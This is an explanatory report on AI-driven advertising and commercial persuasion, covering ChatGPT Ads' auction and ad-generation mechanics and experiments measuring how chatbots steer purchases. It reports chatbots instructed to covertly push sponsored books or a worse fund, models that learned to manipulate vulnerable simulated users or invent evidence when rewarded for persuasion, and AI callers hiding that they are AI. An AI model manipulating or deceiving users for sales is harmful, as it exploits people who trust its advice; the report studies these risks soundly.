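| Second quarter of 2026 | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |

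Every row describes better delivery, including the last, which might look like an early sign of dangerous persuasion. Meta has not reported any of these gains as incremental lift. The improvement seems to come largely from scale. Li and Liu's team found that GEM's performance rises predictably with size and computing power, much as a language model's does, so the gains may well continue. If they do, the system would get better at predicting who will buy. That could still do harm, because software good at finding likely buyers is probably also good at finding people who will fall for a misleading ad.

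Google made its best-known claim of this kind earlier, in May 2025, when it said that advertisers who switched on AI Max, a set of AI tools for search ads, would typically get 14 percent more conversions or conversion value at a similar cost per conversion. AI Max both shows ads on a wider range of searches and rewrites their text, so the figure combines the effects of the two. It, too, counts attributed conversions and does not measure lift.

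This distinction makes a large difference in the boot campaign. Of every 10,000 people who saw the ad, 250 bought boots, and the ad caused 50 of those sales. Suppose the platform credits its ads with all 250 sales and then announces a 15.7 percent increase, or 39 more. If the ads caused all 39, the number of sales they cause has risen from 50 to 89, an increase of nearly 80 percent, which should worry anyone concerned about persuasion. If the ads still cause one sale in five, they cause about eight more sales than before. If the new ranking model is only showing the ad to more people who were going to buy boots anyway, the ads cause no additional sales. Meta's published figures are compatible with all three possibilities. The company already runs thousands of lift tests for its advertisers, so it could narrow the range by publishing their average result each year.

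## How do ads inside AI chatbots work, and what are they optimized for?

Chatbot users often explain what they want, what they can spend and what worries them before any ad appears. OpenAI began selling ads alongside such conversations in February 2026. Its ad system, ChatGPT Ads, now works much like Meta's, with an auction, a model that predicts who will buy and a record of sales.

Conversations give chatbot advertising an advantage over older kinds of advertising. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* contrasts search ads, which respond to an intention the user has just typed as a short query, with social media ads, which rely on conversion data to predict who will be receptive. A chatbot that tracks conversions can use both stated intentions and conversion data, and its users describe their intentions at much greater length than they would in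 a search.

### From a conversation to a sale

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT what to pack for a week of hill walking, then mentions in her second message that she has a weak ankle. While one system writes the answer, another looks for an ad. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), software first turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and uses them to find possible matches among the ads. A language model trained for this job then interprets the chat and nominates candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the model interprets intent over several turns, so her weak ankle can affect which ads it nominates even if her latest message is about socks.

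Advertisers influence the matching with "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations in which their product might be relevant. A boot shop could write "people planning a hike who ask about footwear or ankle support". Hints can be up to 280 characters long, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). They do not work like the exact keywords of search advertising, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says they guarantee nothing. The system also considers the ad's wording, the page it links to and, if the woman has left personalization on, signals from her other chats.

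OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) ruled out ads near health, mental health and politics during the test, and ruled them out for anyone who appeared to be under 18. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, still provide safeguards for "sensitive user contexts". An ad system under such rules has many chances to optimize ads for shopping questions and very few for political ones.

The remaining ads enter what OpenAI calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Weighting by relevance lets a good match beat a higher bid, and "second-price" means that the winner pays only as much as it needed to beat the runner-up. In the simplest version of such an auction:

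rank = bid × relevance

price per click = runner-up's rank ÷ winner's relevance

If the boot shop bids $3.20 with a relevance of 0.9, its rank is 2.88. A general sports retailer that bids $4 with a relevance of 0.6 has a rank of 2.40 and loses. The boot shop then pays 2.40 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.67, if the woman clicks.

The shop doesn't have to choose the $3.20 itself. OpenAI's *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* explains that an advertiser can pick one conversion event, such as a purchase, and state the most it would bid for one. The system then uses the predicted likelihood of a conversion to set the bid in each auction. For a campaign that pays by the click, the basic arithmetic is:

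bid per click = maximum bid per sale × predicted chance that a click leads to a sale

If the shop will bid $40 for a sale and the model estimates an 8 percent chance that the woman will buy after a click, the bid for her click is $3.20. For someone idly curious about mountains, with a 2 percent chance of buying, it is 80 cents. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who set their own click bids start at $3 to $5, so the shop would be competitive in bidding to show the woman its ad but would usually be outbid for the other person.

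The winning ad appears on a card below ChatGPT's answer, with a "sponsored" label, the advertiser's name, a headline, a description and a picture. Another language model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. If the user clicks and buys, the shop can report the sale from the user's browser, using a small piece of code on its website called a pixel, or from its own server, using the Conversions API. OpenAI's developer guide, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, describes the server's reports as more reliable. The shop receives totals and doesn't see the user's conversation.

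The system also uses these reports to choose later ads. This can save the shop a lot of money even if no ad becomes more convincing. At $3.20 a click, the shop pays $160 for each sale when 2 percent of clickers buy, and $40 if better predictions raise that share to 8 percent.

### How the business grew

The US test began on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest subscription, Go. Advertisers at first paid per thousand views. In late March, OpenAI reported, without giving figures, that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It also announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

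On 5 May, OpenAI gave US businesses a self-service tool for buying ChatGPT ads and let them pay per click. *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) described the company's new pixel and Conversions API as a step towards optimization systems "accountable to real outcomes rather than impressions alone". Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company aims for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

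Advertisers wanted to pay for results. Digiday reported in late May that optimization for outcomes such as sales was still in development, and quoted an executive whose other clients planned to hold back until it was available. OpenAI introduced it over the summer. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that pay-per-click and outcome-optimized bidding together accounted for most campaigns. ChatGPT Ads had tens of thousands of advertisers and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

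A billion dollars a year is about one dollar for each of the more than one billion people who were using ChatGPT every week, some of whom pay for versions without ads. Reaching $100 billion would take a hundredfold increase, and OpenAI can get part of it from new countries and new formats. In October it introduced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, and its ads reached 89 countries. Advertisers will also pay more for each view if a larger share of views lead to sales, so OpenAI has a strong reason to improve whatever the rules allow.

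### What advertisers report

OpenAI warns in its FAQ for advertisers that the platform has no performance benchmarks yet. The August announcement gives two examples instead. An online shop earned a threefold return on its ad spending over 28 days, and a technology company that works with OpenAI found that more than 80 percent of visits from ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

OpenAI mentions no control group for either, so neither shows how many of the attributed sales the ads caused. If a shop keeps half the price of each sale as profit before advertising costs, a dollar of ads that returns $3 in attributed sales brings in $1.50 of attributed profit. The shop breaks even if the ads caused two-thirds of those sales, and gets back 30 cents if they caused one-fifth.

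New customers are more encouraging for a shop because they are less likely to have bought from it anyway, but they are weaker evidence of persuasion. Someone who asks ChatGPT to compare hiking boots will probably buy boots somewhere, and the ad may have changed only which shop they buy from.

Another advertiser, Natural Intelligence, runs the comparison sites BestMoney and Top10. *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company credits the ads with more than 1 percent of its finance conversions. This figure, too, is based on attribution, and the company's marketing chief, Hila Gil-Dotan, wants the industry to measure "lift, not last click". Gil-Dotan also thinks attribution misses some of AI's influence, because a person may take ChatGPT's advice, then search for the brand on Google and buy, and the search gets the credit.

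Gil-Dotan also cited independent studies in which ChatGPT's own answer mentioned the advertiser only about 5 percent of the time, and said such a mention usually shapes the decision. If that is right, the most persuasive commercial text in ChatGPT is in its answers, which OpenAI doesn't sell to advertisers.

Ad cards in ChatGPT get few clicks. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, cites Adweek reports of click-through rates as low as 0.91 percent, compared with a benchmark of 6.4 percent for Google Search. The blog attributes the gap more to the format than to the quality of the ads. That seems plausible, since a search ad competes with a page of links, while a ChatGPT card appears below a finished answer.

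OpenAI has responded by encouraging advertisers to look beyond clicks. If they pay for views, the system optimizes for a wider set of conversions, including purchases by people who saw the ad but never clicked. "Selecting Clicks will lower your conversions," OpenAI tells them. Some of that difference could be real, because people notice ads and come back later. But the wider count probably also credits the ads with more purchases that people would have made anyway.

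People who describe exactly what they want to buy are also the most likely to buy it without an ad. Attribution may therefore overcount the sales that ads cause more in a chatbot than in a social media feed. OpenAI could check this with lift tests, because its own system decides which ads each user sees. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), it announced more measurement tools and more partnerships with attribution companies.

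### From choosing ads to writing them

For most of 2026, advertisers wrote their ads and OpenAI's software selected who saw them, a process that uses each ad's title and description. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* therefore recommends writing many versions of each ad, each with a different angle, so that the system can match them to more conversations. The boot shop might write one for bad ankles, another for wet weather and a third for tight budgets. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, called creative variation "a real key to success". Digiday explains in an article on OpenAI's creative tools that more variants also give the auction more signals and ultimately bring the platform more revenue.

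OpenAI's models can now generate the ad variants. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation with redesigned onboarding experience* describes a tool that drafts an ad's image and text and suggests which kinds of conversation to target. The advertiser can edit the draft before it runs.

On 30 October, OpenAI removed that check by default when it switched on "creative enhancements" for self-service campaigns, except where advertisers had opted out. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Enabling Creative Enhancements*, quotes the company's email to advertisers. The software can write new headlines and descriptions, translate them, resize pictures and send people to a different page of the advertiser's site. It can prepare the new versions in advance or create them in real time from the conversation, and they can run without the advertiser's approval. Southern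 (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*, confirmed the switch that day. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) observed that not all advertisers are comfortable with so much automation.

With this feature, "Waterproof boots, free returns" could become "Ankle support for a week in the hills" for the woman with the weak ankle. If the boots do support ankles, she has learned something useful. But if she has also told ChatGPT that she dreads holding her friends back, the same software could write a headline that plays on that fear. OpenAI limits the software to material from the advertiser's existing ads and web pages, and its rules forbid misleading ads. These limits protect her better against false claims than against true claims that play on her fear.

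How fast such a system could learn depends on its feedback. A headline written for one conversation may appear only once, so OpenAI would have to pool results across many headlines, as Meta did for AdLlama. The pooled results might show that mentioning a user's stated problem tends to raise sales. In its email, OpenAI promises better performance but doesn't explain whether it uses recorded sales to train the model that writes the variations. Such training would give ChatGPT Ads the continuous feedback on wording that AdLlama lacked. Even without it, sales can influence the wording indirectly, because the auction favours ads with a higher predicted chance of a conversion.

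Either way, the persuasive text is a headline and a line or two of description under a label, which is much less than a conversation.

### Why it matters that answers are separate

OpenAI has said since the first day of the test that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI details how ads will work in ChatGPT*, Asad Awan, who runs OpenAI's advertising business, described ads and answers as visually and technically separate. This fits the October account of the system, in which the ad services use different models and code from the software that writes replies, and replies still arrive on time if the ad services fail.

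The company describes its answers as "optimized based on what’s most helpful to you". Training the answering model on sales would create a different kind of system. Its reward might look like this:

reward = helpfulness + λ × expected revenue from a sale

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the money counts. In a hypothetical example, ChatGPT could tell the woman that her old boots will do if she adds new insoles, an answer that scores 8.0 for helpfulness. Recommending a new pair scores 7.8, with a 10 percent chance of a sale that earns OpenAI $10, or $1 on average. Training favours the insoles if λ is zero, but if λ is 0.3, the new boots win with a total score of 8.1. A small λ would change little when one answer is clearly better, but it would often affect shopping advice, where many answers are about equally helpful.

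Such a model could also sell in ways that a card cannot, because training could change which products it mentions, which drawbacks it leaves out, and whether it asks a question that leads towards a purchase. It would learn this in ordinary conversations with people who think they are getting advice. Labels would help much less, because there would be no separate ad to label. Williams and Carroll's simulated chatbots, which learned to manipulate the few users who were vulnerable to it, are a closer guide to this kind of system than AdLlama.

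Commercial pressure can still affect the answers even when separate software handles the ads. A company could compare two versions of its chatbot and release the one whose users click more ads, without training either version on sales. Digital Applied also points to a clause in OpenAI's terms that lets it use advertisers' uploaded audience data to develop and improve its products, as well as to deliver ads. Neither possibility is evidence that advertising has changed ChatGPT's answers. Researchers could check for a change by asking the same shopping questions over many months and counting how often the answers recommend advertisers. Comparing free and paid accounts would be quicker, but it would miss any bias that training had introduced into both.

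In the August announcement, OpenAI also promised to explore ways for businesses to interact with consumers "in more native ways in ChatGPT". On 16 September, *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI is testing with selected US advertisers. After clicking an ad, a user can start a labelled conversation with an agent that represents the business, ask it questions and follow a link to the business's website. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that this conversation is "distinct from ChatGPT’s independent answers".

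Critics had expected something like Sponsored Agents, or worse. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that advertisers are unlikely to settle for a labelled box, because ChatGPT's strength is its personal, engaging conversation, and that ads could become part of the answers. The article cites a January post by Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who wrote that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly. Sponsored Agents let people do this without changing ChatGPT's own answers.

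However, OpenAI's promise covers only those answers, not a sponsored agent's replies, so somebody could train the agent on completed sales without breaking the promise. It would then be a sales agent like Javo, except that customers would meet it inside an assistant they already trust. The label and the two clicks needed to reach the agent should help keep users on guard. It is less clear whether they would stay that way after several friendly replies, and experiments in which chatbots promote products suggest that this could matter a lot.

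The evidence that such agents increase sales is still weak. EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT* reports that Smartly, an advertising technology firm, offers a similar format on Meta's platforms, where clicking an ad opens a chat with a shopping agent. Smartly says this format brings in five times the sales of Meta's basic ads. But Smartly sells the format, and people who choose to chat with a shopping agent were probably already more interested in buying.

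### What other companies do

According to *LLM Ads Explained*, Google and Microsoft show ads in their AI products from campaigns that businesses already run, so an advertiser may reach a chatbot's users without intending to. SBC News (2026) likewise reports that existing Google search campaigns can now produce ads in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried advertising and gave it up.

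Companies revise these arrangements often, so the table dates the announcements that may have aged.

| Company | Where ads appear | Do chats inform targeting? | Are answers kept separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On a card below ChatGPT's answer | Yes, including past chats if personalization is on | Yes, by stated policy |
| Google | Below or within AI search answers (2025) | Yes, through the user's questions | Ads carry labels but can sit inside an answer |
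| Microsoft | Below Copilot's answer (2024) | Yes | Ads appear apart from the answer |
| Meta | On Facebook and Instagram (2025) | Yes, chats with Meta AI help to personalize ads there | The announcement concerned ads outside the chat |
| xAI | Within Grok's suggestions, under a plan Elon Musk described to advertisers (2025) | Yes, under the same plan | No, under the same plan |
| Perplexity | Nowhere, since it gave up advertising | No ads to target | No ads to separate |
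| Anthropic | Nowhere in Claude (February 2026) | No ads to target | Yes, by stated policy |

Meta's chatbot can support its advertising business without showing any ads itself. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may see ads for boots on Instagram the next day. The chat improves ad targeting without necessarily making the chatbot's answers less impartial. Musk's plan for Grok comes closest to a chatbot that sells through its own advice, since advertisers would pay to appear among its suggestions. Even that would not amount to training the model on sales, because a paid suggestion can be added to an answer without tuning the rest of the answer to sell the product.

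## How strongly can a conversational AI steer what people buy?

In a recent experiment with e-book readers, a chatbot instructed to promote certain books nearly tripled the share of people who chose them. In two large field trials, sales chatbots raised revenue by 10 and 16 percent. These results can all be right because the experiments measured different things, and it is much easier to influence which book someone takes than whether they spend any money.

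### Steering readers towards a sponsored book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each person picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Unknown to the participants, a random fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

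Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first. The rest talked to a chatbot that searched the catalogue and recommended books. It ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three included a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent.

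| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
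| Persuading chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Conversation by itself made little difference, and the neutral chatbot's lead over the search page was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. The five models did about equally well, and none was a specialized sales model. A company could therefore get this effect by writing a prompt, without any conversion optimization.

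The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3 percent of the people who talked to the openly persuading chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it favoured, so the scores were low mostly because the other participants never became suspicious.

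Labels and a warning lowered the share choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Labels could still be useful, because a rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a rise of one, and the researchers tested the labels about two weeks later on new participants. But even if the fall were 12 points, nearly half of the participants would still have chosen a sponsored book.

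In the transcripts, the chatbots praised almost every sponsored book effusively, so the researchers could not tell whether this helped. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader's tastes. These are only associations, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation. Outright false claims were rare.

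Rules against misleading advertising are hard to apply when a sales agent misleads by omission. The agent could truthfully tell a customer that one brand's hiking boots run narrow, without mentioning that the sponsored pair does too.

### What the chosen book was worth

After choosing, each participant could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept it, depending on the condition, and none of the differences between conditions was significant. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet about two-thirds of participants took the dollar. When the researchers offered $2 in a pilot, almost everyone took the cash.

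Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots "generated genuine conviction", because people kept the books they had been talked into as often as other people kept theirs. A simpler explanation is that many of the books were about equally appealing, so readers lost little by switching. Chatbot users enjoyed the task more than search-page users, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The experiment provides strong evidence that AI can steer people among near-substitutes, but little evidence that it can make them want something badly.

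The experiment does not rule out a modest increase in demand. The researchers recruited about 400 people per condition, enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in which books people chose. They could easily have missed a five-point rise in the share who kept their book, and many shops would welcome a sales increase of that size.

Steering is also valuable to whoever pays for it. Suppose 35 percent of people keep their book whatever the chatbot does, whether or not the book is sponsored. Out of every 100 readers, about 8 would keep a sponsored book after using the search page and 21 after talking to the persuading chatbot. The sponsor's sales would rise by more than 150 percent, even though the same 35 people would keep a book either way. An experiment by the sponsor would correctly measure a large incremental lift, because one seller's lift includes sales taken from other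 sellers.

The participants then learned which books were sponsored and could change their minds. In all three persuasion conditions, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, which means roughly one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that many of them had not connected the word "Sponsored" with the advice they got. Logistical problems later prevented the researchers from delivering any e-books, and they paid out the retail price instead. Nobody knew this during the experiment, so it could not have affected the choices.

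### Worse funds and dearer shirts

Steering can also work when one option is plainly worse. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds. One fund strictly dominated the other, so nobody who understood both would have a financial reason to pick the worse one. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points.

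The chatbot had just as much influence when the researchers told participants that it belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively. So AI can lead people to choose against their own interests, at least when the options are hard to compare. But these participants had to pick one of the two funds, and a chatbot that can influence that choice may not be able to persuade a reluctant person to invest at all.

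AI can also affect how much people spend. In *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025), 265 people each bought an item of clothing on Amazon with a budget of 15 euros and kept whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some asked ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them towards more expensive products. People who used AI spent more than those who used search, and with the steering version the average difference was over a euro. They did not get better-rated products for the extra money.

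An extra euro is a lot on a budget of 15. People who used AI spent more even though they reported less trust in it and found the task harder than people who searched. Zac and Gal attribute the higher spending to the products people saw and the way the chatbots described them. Amazon's search favours bestsellers, while the chatbots favoured established brands, which tend to cost more. The version with steering instructions also used slightly more positive and emotional language. But ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending too, though nobody had trained or told them to sell. Participants had to buy something, so the experiment measured whether AI led them to choose more expensive products but didn't test whether it would have persuaded them to go shopping.

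In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice when a chatbot slips ads into its answers. They asked 179 people to use a chatbot based on GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 for everyday tasks such as planning meals. For some, the chatbot worked products into its answers, with or without a "Sponsored" link at the bottom. About half of the people who had the link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked it. OpenAI says it does not allow ads within ChatGPT's answers.

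Participants rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads. They disliked the practice once they learned about it, and many called it manipulative. In a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) say that the ads influenced people's choices about products. That claim rests largely on participants' own reports. Of the 119 people who used a chatbot with ads, 27 asked it about a product it had advertised, which shows interest. But the researchers did not measure purchases, so the study is stronger evidence that people miss hidden ads than that those ads increase sales.

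### A chatbot that answers shoppers' questions

Real shops can measure sales directly. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomized experiments that a large international online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. One experiment included 44,614 shoppers who had asked for help before buying. Two-thirds got an AI chatbot, and the others got the retailer's usual automatic reply saying customer service was unavailable.

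The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent and increased the share of people who bought something from about 6.0 to 7.3 percent. Part of this could reflect annoyance in the control group, where shoppers who asked a question were turned away. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents and found it about as good. Shoppers who had the chatbot with human backup spent 11.5 percent more than those who had only human agents, although the evidence for that difference was weaker.

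AI raised the retailer's sales most by answering questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered. The retailer's other uses of AI had much smaller effects. Using AI to interpret searches better raised sales by 2.9 percent, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1 percent. Personalized marketing messages and rewritten titles for Google ads had no detectable effect on sales.

That pattern suggests the chatbot helped mostly by informing people, but the experiments can't separate the effects of information and persuasion, and the retailer did not share the transcripts. Buyers did not spend significantly more per purchase, return more products or leave worse ratings. This makes deception less of a concern, though some unhappy customers never return anything. The gains were larger for less experienced shoppers, who probably had more to learn but may also have been easier to influence.

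### A sales agent trained on 4.6 million conversations

Javo comes closer to conversion optimization of a whole conversation. According to *Selling in the Wild*, Javo's developers took an open model, Qwen3-32B, and trained it to imitate the seller in transcripts of 4.6 million commercial conversations. They then trained it on 190,000 pairs of sellers' replies from similar points in a conversation. In each pair, it learned to favour the reply that had come before a step towards a sale, such as a booking, over the one that had come before the customer stalled or left. The developers used more examples to teach it not to invent discounts or make claims that the shop's catalogue didn't support.

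A randomized trial from May to September 2026 included 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites. Most visitors got either no agent, a conversational agent called Javo, or an agent with the same interface and tools as Javo that ran on GPT-5.2. Revenue per visitor was 10.0 percent higher with Javo than with no agent (95 percent confidence interval, 5.1 to 14.9 percent). Among visitors who sent at least one message, conversion was 21.6 percent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2.

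The company that makes Javo ran the trial, and its founder and chief executive, Benjamin Tannenbaum, is the paper's only author. Many of the websites came from Tannenbaum's network of clients and agencies. Tannenbaum does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed or that the study was registered. These are reasons to want a replication, but the trial's randomization and size make it much more informative than the advertisers' reports described earlier.

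One result looks odd. Revenue per visitor was also 16.9 percent higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Together with the 10.0 percent gain over no agent, that implies that the GPT-5.2 agent earned the shops about 6 percent less than having no agent:

1.100 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94

The two estimates have wide intervals, so the true loss could be smaller or zero. Still, Javo's lead over a frontier model may reflect that model's weakness as much as Javo's strength. In a later paper, *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) argues that general assistants behave like advisers and rarely push for a sale. Of 279 replies from older GPT models to people who seemed to want a purchase recommendation, none contained phrases such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". But the GPT-5.2 agent in the trial had instructions from a professional sales trainer, so reluctance to sell may not be the whole explanation, and Tannenbaum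 accepts that the trial does not identify the cause.

A test with simulated customers gives more direct evidence that the training worked. Javo scored 7.01 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.73 for the original Qwen model, 6.21 for the best frontier model and 6.88 for human sellers with at least five years' experience. If Javo's advantage carries over to real customers, that is a reason to monitor how well commercial systems sell, as well as how many people they reach.

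The training did not make Javo noticeably dishonest. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of its messages, compared with 0.56 percent for GPT-5.2, and customers returned no more products than they did without an agent. A version trained without the examples on honest selling scored only slightly higher with simulated customers, 7.13 versus 7.01. In Wei and colleagues' simulated trials, rewarding persuasion led models to invent far more evidence. Javo's results suggest that developers who want to avoid much of this fabrication can do so with little loss in performance.

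### Was Javo as good as human sales staff?

Twenty of the websites already had live chat staff, 59 people in all. On those sites, the trial compared visitors who got the human staff with visitors who got Javo during staffed hours. Of the visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26 percent converted, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with a person. Customers were equally satisfied with both.

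Visitors were randomized before they decided whether to chat, so a comparison of those who chatted is fair only if the same kinds of people chatted in both groups. If one greeting attracts more people who are already keen to buy, that seller will look better even if it is no better at selling. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Javo sells as well as a person does.

Comparing Javo with GPT-5.2 avoids this problem. Visitors in both groups saw the same greeting, and those who chatted sent their first message before either model had written anything of its own. As expected, almost identical shares chatted, 8.07 percent with Javo and 8.06 percent with GPT-5.2. Comparing the chatters in the two groups therefore preserves the benefit of randomization.

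The comparison with human staff is hard to interpret because the two chats may have attracted different kinds of visitors. Javo introduced itself as an AI, while the human chat window showed a person's first name. Over the whole trial, only 5.80 percent of visitors in the human group chatted. Javo may have attracted extra people who were just curious, making its conversion rate look too low, or people who were ready to buy and had one quick question, making it look too high.

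Statisticians can calculate how much difference this could make by removing the surplus chatters from the larger group, once in the way that flatters it most and once in the way that flatters it least. If the overall engagement rates also applied on the 20 staffed sites, about 28 percent of Javo's chatters would be surplus. Javo's conversion rate among the rest could then be anywhere from zero, if the surplus included every buyer, to 15.7 percent, if it included none:

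11.26 × 8.07 ÷ 5.80 ≈ 15.7

Neither extreme is likely, but the calculation shows that the near-tie is weak evidence. A better test would compare all visitors in the two groups, whether or not they chatted. The trial's plan included both analyses, but the results don't report either one.

Javo's low cost may matter more than the exact result. A conversation with Javo cost 6 cents, compared with $3.40 for one with a person. A shop that can't afford to have staff answer every question can afford Javo, so an AI that only equals ordinary sales staff could still greatly increase how often people encounter a skilled seller. The trial compared Javo with 59 ordinary staff, so it doesn't show how Javo would do against the best salespeople with real customers.

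### Where human callers did better

People who contact a shop usually want something from it. Debt collectors have to persuade people to do something unpleasant, and AI has done worse at this. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers.

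Human callers then took over all the cases, and the gap shrank to 0.8 points by day 30 but barely narrowed further over the next 11 months. The lender also left nearly all debts below 300 yuan with AI callers permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below that cut-off with those just above it and estimated that the AI's shortfall peaked at 9 points after about a month.

Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI caller than to a human one, and less likely to keep the promise if they made one. People may feel little obligation to a machine. If so, that would limit AI persuasion, because many requests depend on guilt, loyalty or a wish not to let somebody down. But the lender's voice system had its most important upgrade in 2021 and was far less capable in conversation than current models.

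Another pair of field experiments, in loan collection, had the opposite result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, AI agents that did not disclose that they were AI collected 49 to 94 percent more than human workers when they displayed an emotion that suited the situation. The lack of disclosure may have helped. In an earlier experiment on loan renewals, described by Choi and colleagues, AI callers did as well as proficient human callers, but their success rate fell by about 80 percent when they began by saying that they were AI. Javo said it was AI in its greeting and still raised revenue, so the effect of disclosure may be smaller now, or smaller for customers who start the conversation themselves.

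### Why laboratory effects are so much larger

Reports of these experiments often compare figures in different units. An increase from 22.4 to 61.2 percent is 39 percentage points, whereas Javo's 10 percent is a relative increase in a small amount of revenue per visitor. The results are easier to compare as the number of extra people per 10,000 who did what the seller wanted. Converting Javo's result requires a baseline, so the table uses the 2.2 percent conversion rate that the trial's planners assumed. The table also assumes that Javo affected only the people who chatted.

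| Experiment | What the seller wanted | Compared with | Extra people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Choose a sponsored book | Search page | 3,880 participants |
| Fang and colleagues | Buy something | Notice that no help was available | 131 people who asked for help |
| Javo | Buy, book or enquire | No agent | About 18 visitors, or 220 chatters |

The laboratory effect is more than 200 times the effect on Javo's visitors. Most of those visitors never talked to Javo, which accounts for a factor of about 12. Among those who did, the effect is about 2 percentage points, the same order of magnitude as the 1.3 points in Fang and colleagues' experiment. The laboratory effect is still about 18 times the effect on visitors who talked to Javo.

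Much of the remaining gap comes from the difference between choosing what to buy and choosing whether to buy. Everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, so an agent could have influenced any participant's choice. Nearly everyone who visits a shop's website leaves without buying, and most of them were never going to buy. An agent can change the result only for people who are close to a decision.

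Salvi and colleagues' results support this explanation. After the same conversations, the same participants showed a very large shift in which book they chose but no significant shift in whether they preferred a book to a dollar. Because this gap between steering and selling appears within a single laboratory experiment, it can't be due only to artificial conditions or unusual participants.

Both effects could occur in the same shop. Suppose 10,000 people visit the boot shop's website and 807 of them chat with an agent like Javo. About 91 of those 807 would buy boots at Javo's conversion rate, including about 18 who would not have bought without the agent. Suppose the agent also promotes one brand as effectively as the persuading chatbot promoted sponsored books. About 35 of the 91 buyers would then choose different boots than they would have without the promotion. The promoted brand's sales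 would rise dramatically, while the shop's total sales would rise by only 8 percent.

The participants also had little at stake. Those who chose the sponsored book gave up, at most, a slightly preferable book or a dollar, while someone who buys a sofa may have to give up a holiday. The researchers asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, and the chatbot controlled which books they saw. Ordinary shoppers can read reviews, ask a friend or compare prices on other sites.

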